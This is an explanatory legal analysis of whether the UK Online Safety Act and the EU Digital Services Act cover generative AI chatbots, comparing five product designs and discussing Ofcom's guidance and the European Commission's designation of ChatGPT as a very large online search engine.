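# Does online safety law written for social media fit generative AI models?

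## What do platform safety laws regulate, and how does a generative model differ?

Online safety laws set out what the companies behind websites and apps must do about illegal and harmful material on their services. The two main European examples are the UK's Online Safety Act (OSA) and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Their drafters had social networks, video sites, forums, marketplaces and search engines in mind, where the harmful item usually comes from a user or from somebody else's website. A generative model, by contrast, is a computer program that produces new material when someone asks for it, after a developer has trained it on very large amounts of text, images or sound. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. The drafters' focus is partly explained by timing. The UK government published its draft bill in May 2021, and the EU adopted the DSA on 19 October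 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The two laws

In October 2023 the UK Parliament passed the *Online Safety Act 2023*. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes*, it applies to companies that run user-to-user services (where one user can come across what another has posted), run search services (which search more than one website or database), or publish pornography themselves. The Act covers a company abroad if its service has a significant number of UK users or is aimed at the UK market. User-to-user and search providers must assess the risk that people will meet illegal content on the service, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and give users a way to report and complain. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also protect them from some legal material, such as posts that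 promote suicide or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes codes of practice. A provider that follows a code counts as having complied, though it may choose other measures. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In extreme cases, with a court's agreement, it can make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers stop dealing with a site, according to the UK government's explainer, *Online Safety Act* (2025). The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, gives mid-2027 as the expected date for the rest.

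The DSA regulates "intermediary services", which transmit, temporarily copy or store information for their users, and it applies to any provider that offers them in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, describe its duties as layers. All intermediaries have a basic set of duties. Hosting services, which store what users give them, have more, and online platforms, which also spread that material to the public, have more still (small firms are exempt from most of this layer). The heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors across society. The Commission supervises these very large services and national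 regulators supervise most of the rest, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The DSA also keeps an older European rule that a company storing a user's illegal post is not liable for it as long as the company does not know the post is illegal and acts promptly on finding out. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that without such a rule, providers would have more reason to delete lawful posts for fear of liability.

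Both laws are therefore written for a company that manages risks from content other people supply. Section 9 of the OSA requires a provider to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread on its service. Section 10 requires systems that minimise how long the worst illegal content stays up and swiftly remove illegal content once somebody alerts the provider. On a social network, a user might post tips for hiding skipped meals. The network's algorithm shows the post to teenagers, a parent reports it, and a moderator deletes it. Each of those events concerns an item that a user posted and that other people can find.

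The OSA also regulates how services are designed. Under section 1, services should be "safe by design", and the duties in section 10 extend to the design of algorithms and other features. These provisions depend much less on there being a post to delete, and they are easier to imagine applying to a model.

### How many people use chatbots

Most people in the UK now use chatbots, and children use them more than adults do. Ofcom published the latest figures on 24 November 2026, in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. It had surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Of the children who go online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, as Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) sets out. Among those users, 53% had turned to one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to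 talk to; a child could give several reasons. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the child users did so daily, and that 64% of adults had used a chatbot. (Telecompaper attaches the 81% to ages 11 to 17, so the age range behind the headline figure is not quite settled.)

These figures are self-reported and measure use, not harm. Across the wider age range, the 9% of users comes to about one in fourteen online children. A separate Ofcom survey, *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, found that 54% of adults use AI tools. It measured something different, so the gap between 54% and 64% can't be used to estimate growth.

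### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot how to hide skipped meals from her parents. What she reads depends first on the model, which the developer shaped before she typed anything. In the first stage of training, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a sentence. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies. This second stage strongly influences whether the model gives her advice, refuses, or suggests that she talk to a doctor. The developer can change the result at both stages, by choosing which text to train on and which replies to reward.

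Her message then goes to the deployer, the company that offers the model in a product (often the developer itself). A typical product handles it like this:

1. An input filter, usually a smaller model that sorts messages by risk, checks the question. The deployer chooses what to block, and can send a fixed reply instead, such as a helpline number.
2. The software joins her question, the "prompt", to the earlier conversation and to hidden instructions that the deployer has written and the user does not normally see. The deployer can use these to set a personality, rule out topics or have the model treat the user as a minor.
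3. If the product has live web search, the software fetches relevant pages from an index and adds them to the text. The model then composes its answer from them, as ima.press explains in a summary of Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025). Here the provider can change which sites the search may draw on.
4. The model generates the reply one fragment at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the cycle repeats. The amount of randomness is a setting.
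5. An output filter checks the reply and can cut it off or replace it.

Some products skip some of these steps, and deployers have other controls that don't change the wording, such as age checks or session time limits.

AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* distinguishes between moderating a model's behaviour and moderating its content. Training and hidden instructions moderate behaviour by changing what the model tends to produce, while filters moderate content by catching particular messages or replies. Filtering is closer to what a social network's moderators do. The distinction also affects who can act. A deployer that rents a model from another company can rewrite its own instructions in minutes but usually has little say over the original training, whereas a change in training can reach every product that adopts the new version.

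### Four differences from a social network

A social network ranks and recommends posts, and the ranking can itself cause harm, but users write the posts. A chatbot's provider runs the system that writes the replies. The user also contributes to a reply, sometimes a great deal, since some people work hard to talk models out of their safeguards. Even so, a reply that no one has shared is a hard case, because it is awkward to describe it as something the user supplied and the company merely stored. Replies that users post publicly are easier to classify. In *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), Ofcom treats AI-made material that users share on a user-to-user service exactly like material that a person made.

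That answer usually reaches one person. A post about skipped meals may have thousands of readers, any of whom can report it, but only the girl in the example sees the model's reply, which she asked for. Private messages on a social network also have a single reader, but a second human being is involved in sending them. The risk can still be large, because the same weakness in a model can appear in a great many separate conversations, none of which looks like spreading content.

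The reply also did not exist until she asked. Platforms stop many known illegal images by comparing each upload with a database of earlier ones, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. Deleting a chatbot's reply afterwards does little good either, because its one reader has already read it. Platforms have a similar problem with live video. To prevent the harm, a provider has to change the system that produces the replies or catch harmful replies before they appear on the screen.

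A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. The causes include randomness in step 4, the earlier conversation, hidden instructions and silent updates to the model. A moderator can judge a post once because it stays the same whoever looks at it, but judging a model means estimating how often it gives dangerous replies. If a question draws a dangerous reply once in 200 attempts, a tester who asks it ten times has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a million such questions would produce around 5,000 dangerous replies.

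Some harms may arise over many replies rather than in any single one. Children of the Digital Age cites a concern from Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), that the risk can lie in how a relationship with a chatbot develops over time. It gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Every answer might be harmless, yet the child might stop talking to the friends. Researchers have not yet established how often this happens or what effects it has, but if it does happen, a search for prohibited items would miss it.

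Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that generative AI is the next step after search engines and social media and belongs in the same regulatory category. All three concentrate control over information in a few companies and depend on algorithms and large stores of data. They also create similar problems, including echo chambers and the decline of the editors and institutions that used to decide what reached the public. Abiri therefore finds the DSA better suited to AI's role as a medium than the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk.

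Abiri's argument is persuasive about the purposes of regulation but less so about its mechanics. Two technologies can raise the same worry about power over public debate even if only one of them has posts to take down. Several of Abiri's preferred tools (more competition, or a legal duty on companies to act in their users' interests) are also not procedures for handling content.

### Five product designs

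Both laws attach to services, so a single model can face different rules depending on the product around it. Five designs differ in ways that matter:

(a) A standalone chatbot answers from its own model without searching the live web, and users cannot share content with each other inside the service. All four differences apply fully to it.

(b) When a chatbot searches the live web, the provider's system writes the answer, but much of the material comes from other people's websites. Ofcom groups such chatbots, including ChatGPT, with the AI summaries that Google places above its search results.

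(c) A chatbot built into a social network can reply among people's posts. On X, users can call on the Grok chatbot in a public thread, where other people can read its reply too.

(d) A library of user-made character bots lets people design chatbots for other users, typically by adding a name, a backstory and some instructions to the provider's model. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, summarises a 2024 letter in which Ofcom singled out bots that mimic real and fictional people. Because a user writes some of the hidden instructions, the model's developer, the character's author and the person chatting with it all shape the reply.

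(e) Anyone can copy the parameters of a downloadable, or open-weight, model and run it on their own computer. The user may then get answers without going through a company, and so without filters, age checks or records other than those the user adds. The developer loses most of its influence at release because it cannot recall or correct copies people already have.

Some products change category during use. A chatbot with optional web search, for example, moves from (a) to (b) when the user turns search on mid-conversation.

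## When does the UK's Online Safety Act cover an AI chatbot?

The internet lawyer Smith points out in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?* that the Act, as passed in 2023, mentioned artificial intelligence only once, in a definition of the technology that services use to detect harmful content and behaviour. A chatbot therefore comes under the Act only if it fits one of three general definitions: a user-to-user service, a search service, or a service whose provider publishes pornographic content. According to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, more than 100,000 services of all kinds might fit.

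In its December 2025 explainer, Ofcom reduced the three definitions to a short test for chatbots. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people cannot use it to interact with other users, it does not search several websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The law firm RPC, in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), concluded that many standalone chatbots meet all three conditions.

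### The service and the answer

Ofcom's test determines only whether the Act covers the service, and whether the Act covers a particular answer is a separate question. A social network, for example, is a regulated service, but it has no duty to assess or take down a help page that its own staff wrote, because no user posted it. Ofcom (2026) drew the same distinction for chatbots in a February update on its investigation of X, saying that the Act does not necessarily cover everything an in-scope chatbot generates.

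This happens because the Act ties its duties to kinds of content. Part 3, which contains the duties on illegal content and on protecting children, requires user-to-user providers to deal with "user-generated content" and search providers to deal with "search content". Section 25 limits a search provider's duties to its search content and to the design, operation and use of its search engine. If an answer is neither kind of content, the provider may have no clear duty under Part 3 to prevent it, even when the service is fully regulated.

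### Sharing with other users

Section 3 of the Act defines a user-to-user service broadly. A service qualifies if it has a function that lets users share content with one another, even if nobody has used it, and regardless of what proportion of its content is user-made. An app in which a model writes 99.9% of the text is still a user-to-user service if it has one working share feature.

The content has to reach the other user "by means of" the service. If the fifteen-year-old who asked about skipped meals copies the chatbot's reply into a WhatsApp message, her friend encounters it on WhatsApp, and the chatbot's own status does not change. A group chat inside the app would change it. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives group chats as an example, whether the chatbot is the whole product or a small part of a bigger one. Taylor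 Wessing contrasts two companion apps. On Replika, each user talks to a companion and never sees other users' content. On GirlfriendGPT, users can share the characters they make, which seems to make it a user-to-user service.

A standalone chatbot (a) does not meet this definition, and neither does one with web search (b). A social network with a built-in chatbot (c) does, but it would qualify even without the chatbot. A library of character bots (d) qualifies because users can find characters that other users made.

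An open-weight model (e) running on someone's own computer is not an internet service. The website it was downloaded from may be a user-to-user service, since the Act's definition of content includes "data of any description", which seems to cover a model file that a user uploads. Even then, the Act would not cover the answers the model later gives on a laptop. If someone offers an open-weight model through a public website, the site falls under whichever of the other four designs it matches.

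Section 55(3) sets the test for whether a chatbot's answer is user-generated content. A user must have generated, uploaded or shared it on the service, and it must be something that "may be encountered by another user, or other users". A reply that someone posts to a group meets both conditions. It is less clear whether a reply meets them if a user could share it with one click but doesn't. For services, section 3(2) makes the possibility of sharing enough, but section 55 has no matching rule for content. Ofcom's wording varies. In the body of its February 2026 update, Ofcom wrote that generated images are in scope if they "can be shared" with other users, but in a footnote it explained user-generated content as content "shared by users with each other".

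If a chatbot has a share button, the wider reading would bring every private reply under the Part 3 duties, while the narrower reading would bring in the service but only the replies that people share. No court has ruled on the point, but the narrower reading seems more natural because nobody else can encounter a private reply until the user shares it.

### Who generated the reply?

Section 55(3) also requires a user to have generated, uploaded or shared the content, and a model is not obviously a user. Under section 55(4)(a), content from an automated tool "applied by the user" counts as the user's own, so if someone drafts a post with ChatGPT and publishes it on a forum, the post is theirs. Under section 55(4)(b), a bot is itself a user if its functions include "interacting with user-generated content" and it is "not controlled by or on behalf of the provider". A bot that an outsider runs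 on a social network can therefore be a user, in which case its posts are user-generated content even though no person wrote them.

The network's own bot is not a user, so Taylor Wessing's lawyers argue that output from accounts the provider controls is not user-generated and that the provider's duty to act on content does not cover it. As far as paragraph (b) goes, the argument follows directly from the wording. It also fits section 227, which excludes a provider's own staff from the definition of "user" while they are doing their jobs. Oddly, though, the network has to deal with tips for hiding skipped meals if an outsider's bot posts them in a thread, but arguably not if its own bot does, even though it has far more control over its own bot.

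Paragraph (a) may offer a way round this. When someone on X calls Grok into a thread, that person has arguably "applied" an automated tool and so generated the reply. For chatbots that users hire from outside companies, Taylor Wessing's lawyers think the test in paragraph (a) is whether the user applies the tool, regardless of who controls it. Extending that reading to every question put to a platform's own bot would go further, and paragraph (b) would then exclude very little, since most chatbots respond only when prompted. This argument is also untested. The dispute matters less once another user reposts the reply, because the repost is plainly user-generated.

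Character bots are the most disputed case. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom said that when one user makes a bot available to others, any text, image or video the bot produces is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, calls this questionable. Section 55(3) requires that another user may encounter the content, and a private exchange between one person and a bot probably involves no other user.

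Suppose Amir designs a character and publishes it in the library, and Beth then chats with it alone. Who generated the replies?

- If Beth did, by prompting the bot, then nobody else encounters them and Rei-Anderson is right.
- If Amir did, through a tool that he applied when he wrote its instructions, then Beth is "another user" and Ofcom is right. The privacy of the chat is no obstacle, because the Act's definition of content covers private communications.
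- If the bot itself did, Beth has again encountered another user's content. But that requires the bot to be outside the provider's control, and the provider runs the model behind it.
- If the provider did, the replies are not user-generated at all.

The text alone doesn't settle which of these is right. It does establish that the library is a user-to-user service, and that the name and backstory Amir wrote are user-generated content if other users can see them. The more he shaped the character's replies, the stronger the case for treating them as his. If he instructed it to praise fasting, its replies are closer to his own speech than if he gave it only a name and a picture and left nearly all the wording to the provider's model.

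Ofcom seems to have moved closer to Rei-Anderson's position since. In the February 2026 footnote, Ofcom wrote that Part 3 does not cover what a chatbot generates in a one-to-one exchange without web search or sharing. The footnote does not mention user-made bots, so it's unclear whether Ofcom has given up its earlier view.

### Searching the web

Section 229 excludes services that search only one website or database, so it doesn't cover a council's help bot that searches only the council's own website. According to the 2024 letter, a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums is covered. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the government minister Narayan (2025) also described AI services that search live websites as regulated. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page offers UK users a form for complaining that the company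 has not met its obligations under the Act. OpenAI evidently accepts that it has some obligations, but the form doesn't show whether it regards ChatGPT's answers as search content.

A chatbot might not be a search service if its deployer sends users' queries to a search engine that another company runs. Under section 229(2), a service does not "include" a search engine if the person who controls the engine controls no other part of the service. Taylor Wessing's lawyers raised this question in 2025, and Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), which closely follows the same analysis, still leaves it open.

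To identify a search service's provider, section 226 of the Act defines a search engine's operations as those that let users make search requests and "generate responses to those requests". A chatbot company takes the requests and writes the responses, even when another company owns the index, so it appears to be the provider. But section 226 doesn't determine whether there is a search service in the first place.

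Whether a chatbot's answer counts as search content depends on section 57, which defines search content as what people may encounter "in or via" search results, except paid advertisements and most material from recognised news publishers. Search results are content that the search engine presents to a user in response to the user's request. "Via" covers a page that the user opens by clicking on a result, but not anything the user goes on to from there. If a chatbot puts a link to a forum that promotes eating disorders under its answer, both the link and the forum page it opens are search content. It is harder to decide whether the text above the link, which the model wrote, is search content too.

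Rei-Anderson has two doubts about that paragraph. The Act may regulate only the material the search finds, not the text the model composes from it. And when a chatbot searches on someone's behalf, it may not be responding to a search request "made by the user". Taylor Wessing's lawyers disagree about composed text, because the definition doesn't limit search results to copies of other people's material. Smith similarly reasons that if a search service uses AI, the AI-driven parts are in scope along with the rest.

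The Act's wording supports Taylor Wessing and Smith on composed text. Section 57 does not require a third party to have written the content, and conventional search engines also add their own material to results pages. Rei-Anderson's point about the request is strongest where the user asks for something else, such as help with an essay, and the software runs a search without being asked. It is weaker where the user types a plain factual question, because section 57(4) treats searching "by any means" as a search. Neither side resolves the problem of mixed answers, in which one sentence may come from a page the model has just fetched and the next from its training, and the reader can't tell which is which. The courts have not considered any of these questions.

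Even on Ofcom's reading, coverage can change mid-conversation. Ofcom wrote in February 2026 that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally out of scope, and its footnote applies the same reasoning to other content. So if the chatbot runs a search to answer the girl's question, the reply may well be search content. If she follows up and the model answers from its training alone, the second reply probably isn't, although the service is still a regulated search service. An app with both web search and a sharing function is a "combined service" under the Act and has the duties of both kinds of service.

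### Pornographic images

Parliament wrote the pornography rules with generative tools in mind. Under section 79, they cover pornographic content that a provider publishes or displays, including through an automated tool that it makes available to users. They explicitly include content that a tool generates from a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it and only for a moment. A private audience and a machine author, which cause so much difficulty under Part 3, therefore don't stop these rules from applying.

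This drafting also bears on the disputes over Part 3. Parliament expressly covered machine-made content with a single viewer in the pornography provisions, but used no such words in section 55. A court could reasonably infer that the ordinary duties do not extend to private replies, which would help Rei-Anderson.

The pornography rules are narrow, however. They exclude text-only content, so they don't cover written sexual role-play, no matter how explicit. Their main requirement, in section 81, is that providers use an age check that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child and keep a written record of how the check works. The rules don't cover advice on suicide or eating disorders, and a provider doesn't breach them if an adult passes the check and then generates illegal images.

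Ofcom's test also differs slightly from the statute, because Ofcom asks whether a chatbot can generate pornographic content, whereas section 80 applies where a service actually publishes or displays some. An image generator with many users and weak filters would soon meet both tests. Ofcom has started to use these powers against chatbots, opening an investigation into Novi Ltd over the age checks on its AI companion, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks*.

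For character bots, the pornography rules in Part 5 are a fallback, covering only content that is not user-generated (section 79(7)). If Ofcom's 2024 view is right, a pornographic image from Amir's character is user-generated, and the child-protection duties in Part 3 apply to it. If Rei-Anderson is right, the image is not user-generated, and the age-check duty in Part 5 applies instead. Part 5 covers only pornography, so it would not apply to the same character's advice on skipping meals, even if Rei-Anderson is right.

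### How the five designs come out

In the table, a private answer is one that only the person who asked has seen, and "pornographic media" means images, video or audio.

| Design | User-to-user service? | Search service? | Pornography rules? | Does Part 3 cover a private answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Standalone chatbot | No | No | If it generates pornographic media | No |
| (b) Chatbot with live web search | Only if users can share content inside it | Yes, though unsettled if another company controls the engine | If it generates pornographic media | Probably, if a search produced it; Rei-Anderson doubts this |
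| (c) Chatbot inside a social network | Yes | Only if it searches several sites or databases | If it generates pornographic media | Probably not, unless a search produced it |
| (d) Library of user-made character bots | Yes | Only if the bots search several sites or databases | If they generate pornographic media that is not user-generated | Disputed: yes in Ofcom's 2024 letter, probably not for Rei-Anderson |
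| (e) Open-weight model on the user's own computer | No | No | No | No |

### The gap

Two hypothetical apps use the same model with the same hidden instructions. Neither lets users share anything, and only one can search the web. The girl asks both how to hide skipped meals and gets the same harmful reply. If children are likely to use the app with web search, its provider must assess the risks to them, take steps to protect them and set up a way to complain. The other app's provider has no duties under the Act. Web search may make a chatbot's answers better or worse, but whether an app has it is a poor guide to whether the model will help a child starve herself. A provider could take its app outside the Act by removing web search, without making the model any safer.

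In February 2026, Ofcom announced that because of this gap it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, though its investigation of X continued. The government accepts that chatbots with similar risks can have different protections (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026) and is consulting on how to use a new power to change this.

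It is difficult to say how many people the gap affects, because Ofcom's headline figures on chatbot use do not separate the services inside the Act from those outside it. Rei-Anderson notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have all had web search for some time, so the services that fall entirely outside the Act are more likely to be companion apps and other specialised products. The gap is much wider if we count answers instead of services, because it then includes the private replies that ChatGPT and its competitors give without running a search.

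## When does the EU's Digital Services Act cover an AI chatbot?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under the DSA's strictest duties. The Commission's published reasoning is two sentences long and relies on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. As in the UK, it is therefore much less certain whether the law covers answers that a model writes without searching.

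### The DSA's categories

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) applies only to intermediary services. Article 3 defines three basic kinds (mere conduit, caching and hosting) and two others, online platforms and online search engines. A service's users are called "recipients" and can be businesses or consumers.

| Category | Key words of the definition | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
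| Mere conduit, Article 3(g)(i) | Transmits "information provided by a recipient of the service", or gives access to a network | Broadband provider |
| Caching, Article 3(g)(ii) | Stores such information temporarily, "for the sole purpose of making more efficient" its onward transmission | Network that keeps copies of web pages close to readers |
| Hosting, Article 3(g)(iii) | Stores "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service" | Cloud storage |
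| Online platform, Article 3(i) | A hosting service that also "disseminates information to the public" at a recipient's request | Social network |
| Online search engine, Article 3(j) | "An intermediary service" that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns "results in any format" | Google Search |

A chatbot is neither a mere conduit nor a cache. A mere conduit, such as a broadband company, delivers a message unaltered to somebody else, and a cache keeps a copy only to speed up delivery. When the fifteen-year-old asks how to hide skipped meals, her question goes only to the provider's system, which generates new text in reply. The other three categories are harder to rule out.

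### What does the user provide?

Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative models are not hosts, because people who type prompts are requesting information and hardly providing it. They also relied on a 2011 judgment about eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace is no longer neutral if it helps promote its sellers' offers. A company whose system composes the whole text is even less neutral.

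Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that ChatGPT does not host its own replies, but argue that it hosts users' prompts. OpenAI stores these prompts so that users can continue a conversation and return to it later. Lorente and Gardhouse think users implicitly request this storage by using the service.

That is plausible for a saved chat history, which many people use deliberately. As a general principle it goes too far, because nearly every website keeps something its visitors type, and counting implied requests would make airlines and banks hosts. It would also do little for the girl in the example, because OpenAI's hosting duties would apply to her question, while the harmful part of the exchange is the reply.

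OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. OpenAI may therefore accept that it hosts some content, though it doesn't specify which.

The case for coverage is much stronger for custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. These users upload the material on purpose and expect OpenAI to keep it until they delete it. The same goes for any library of user-made character bots (d), where the company hosts the backstories that users write and save.

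### Are shared chats and custom bots public?

A host becomes an online platform when it makes a user's information available, at that user's request, to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". Recital 14 adds that other users must be able to reach the information easily, without any further action by the person who provided it. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

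An ordinary chat is not public in this sense, but a shared one comes closer because ChatGPT lets a user create a link that anyone can open. Lorente and Gardhouse think shared chats still fall short because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where strangers could find them. Their view fits the recital, since the person who made the link normally has to pass it on before anyone else can use it. A public gallery would change the result, and they note that Meta has already begun to show some users' chatbot conversations publicly. In such a gallery, the user arguably provides the model's replies as well as their own messages, as with AI-written posts under the OSA.

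Custom GPTs are more public than shared chats. Their makers can list them inside ChatGPT, where any registered user can search for and open them. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that these GPTs make ChatGPT an online platform as well as a search engine, because recital 14 concerns whether something is available, not how many people use it.

The number of people a feature reaches may still matter, because Article 3(i) exempts publishing that is only "a minor and purely ancillary feature" of another service. The feature must be technically unusable without the main service, and the provider must not be using it to avoid the rules. Recital 13 gives the example of readers' comments on a newspaper's website. OpenAI could argue that custom GPTs are a minor feature, since they cannot run without ChatGPT and the company has not published how many people use them. An app that consists mostly of user-made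 characters could not make this argument.

Even where the platform label fits, it fits the bot better than the conversation. The UK dispute over character bots stems from the same problem. Beth could report Amir's character as illegal and have the company remove it, but her private exchange with it does not become published content just because the service is a platform.

For the top tier, a platform also needs 45 million monthly "active recipients". Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who submits a prompt, but the Commission's treatment of WhatsApp suggests a narrower count. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million people who use Channels, its public broadcasting feature, rather than everyone who sends messages on it.

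### Is a chatbot a search engine?

When live search is on, ChatGPT fits the definition in Article 3(j) well. It accepts a question on any subject, searches the web for relevant pages and answers with a summary and links. The phrase "results in any format" leaves room for a summary, and a recital in the EU's AI Act describes chatbots that search the web in similar terms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say they made this argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. They add that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024.

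Lorente and Gardhouse point out that the definition requires searches of all websites only "in principle", so it doesn't matter that some websites block OpenAI's software from reading their pages. Even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. Article 3(j) depends on what the service allows its users to do and has no rule about who controls the index, so it also doesn't seem to matter that ChatGPT gets some of its results from other companies' search engines. That does create real doubt under the OSA.

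The best argument against the designation is that ChatGPT may not be "an intermediary service", as the opening words of Article 3(j) require. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University observes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that intermediaries are supposed to be neutral towards content other people produce. A chatbot's provider produces most of the content itself, which looks more like editorial work. João Pedro Quintais of the University of Amsterdam, cited in The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, likewise sees ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher of its own material.

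A company could argue in court that a chatbot that writes its own text is not a search engine under the Digital Services Act, even when it searches the web. Article 3(g) lists only three kinds of intermediary service, those that carry, cache or host information, and a search engine must presumably be one of them. A system that writes its own text does not carry, cache or host that text for anybody, so it is not an intermediary and cannot be a search engine.

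The first step of that argument is almost as hard to apply to Google. Lorente and Gardhouse cite Botero Arcila (2023), who found that search engines "don't fit squarely" into any of the DSA's intermediary categories. Botero Arcila thought hosting was the most likely fit, by analogy with a Court of Justice ruling on Google's advertising service, and reasoned that ChatGPT might qualify in the same way because it stores queries and information about users. Lorente and Gardhouse agree, and add as support that the Council of the EU wanted to list search engines separately but the final text does not. This is weak evidence, since the negotiators may have dropped the proposal simply because they could not agree on where search engines belonged.

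The DSA clearly covers Google Search, whichever basic category it falls into. Several of the DSA's articles explicitly impose duties on search engines, and the Commission designated Google Search and Bing under it in 2023. A court is therefore unlikely to accept an argument for exempting chatbots that would also exempt these search engines.

The point about authorship is more serious, but the eBay judgment does not settle it. The Court was deciding whether eBay could rely on the host's exemption from liability. The DSA treats that exemption separately from its duties of care, so a company can lose the exemption and still have the duties. It also makes sense to call ChatGPT an intermediary when it summarises pages it has just fetched, because website owners supplied the substance and can ask OpenAI not to fetch their pages. The owners arguably count as recipients themselves, because the DSA's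 definition includes people who use a service to make information accessible.

The points above give little support for treating ChatGPT as a search engine when web search is off. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it remains one even when it answers from its training alone, because it serves the same function. People ask it the same kinds of questions, and its training data included much of the public internet. They also cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that, for many facts, a language model's internal calculation is close to a simple look-up. On this view, the trained model serves as a kind of index, and someone asking about a medicine's side effects doesn't know or care whether the software consulted a live page.

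The functional argument is a good reason to change the law, but it depends on too broad a reading of the present text. Article 3(j) requires searches of websites, and a model that answers from its parameters doesn't search any. The research on look-ups concerns how a model recalls what it learned, much as a doctor answers from memory. If meeting people's need for information were enough, an encyclopedia app would be a search engine. The Commission has not read the law that broadly either, since it justified the designation by citing ChatGPT's web searches.

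### The designation of ChatGPT

Article 24(2) requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. OpenAI reported 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it. In April 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models could fall under the DSA but that this needed a "case-by-case" analysis (GDN Online). Later that month OpenAI published a new figure of about 159 million (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

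The Commission then designated ChatGPT under Article 33. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's explanation that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive this status. The Commission listed 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. PPC Land notes that these are the companies' own figures, which the Commission publishes without endorsing the method behind them. OpenAI has since reported 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026, 54% more than a year earlier.

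All three of OpenAI's figures cover only the search feature. Under Article 3(q), an active recipient of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented" in response. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, partly because the software, rather than the user, usually controls when it searches. Both methods put ChatGPT far above the threshold, but they could give different results for a smaller rival with, for example, 60 million EU users, of whom 40 million receive an answer that uses search in a typical month. The Commission could designate that rival only under Lorente and Gardhouse's method. If OpenAI's method is right, a provider near the threshold could also stay below it by making its chatbot search less often.

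OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the additional duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", though some press reports give earlier dates. The Irish media regulator will supervise ChatGPT alongside the Commission because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Dublin.

OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the designation in court, although Amazon and Zalando challenged theirs. A company normally has two months and ten days from notification to ask the EU courts to annul a decision, so the deadline has probably passed. OpenAI could still dispute the scope of the designation if the Commission later accuses it of a breach.

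### The search function or the whole product?

The Commission designated ChatGPT, not ChatGPT search, and its explanation describes ChatGPT as a whole as the hybrid service. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision as not separating the product's functions. On a broad reading, the strictest duties apply to every conversation with ChatGPT.

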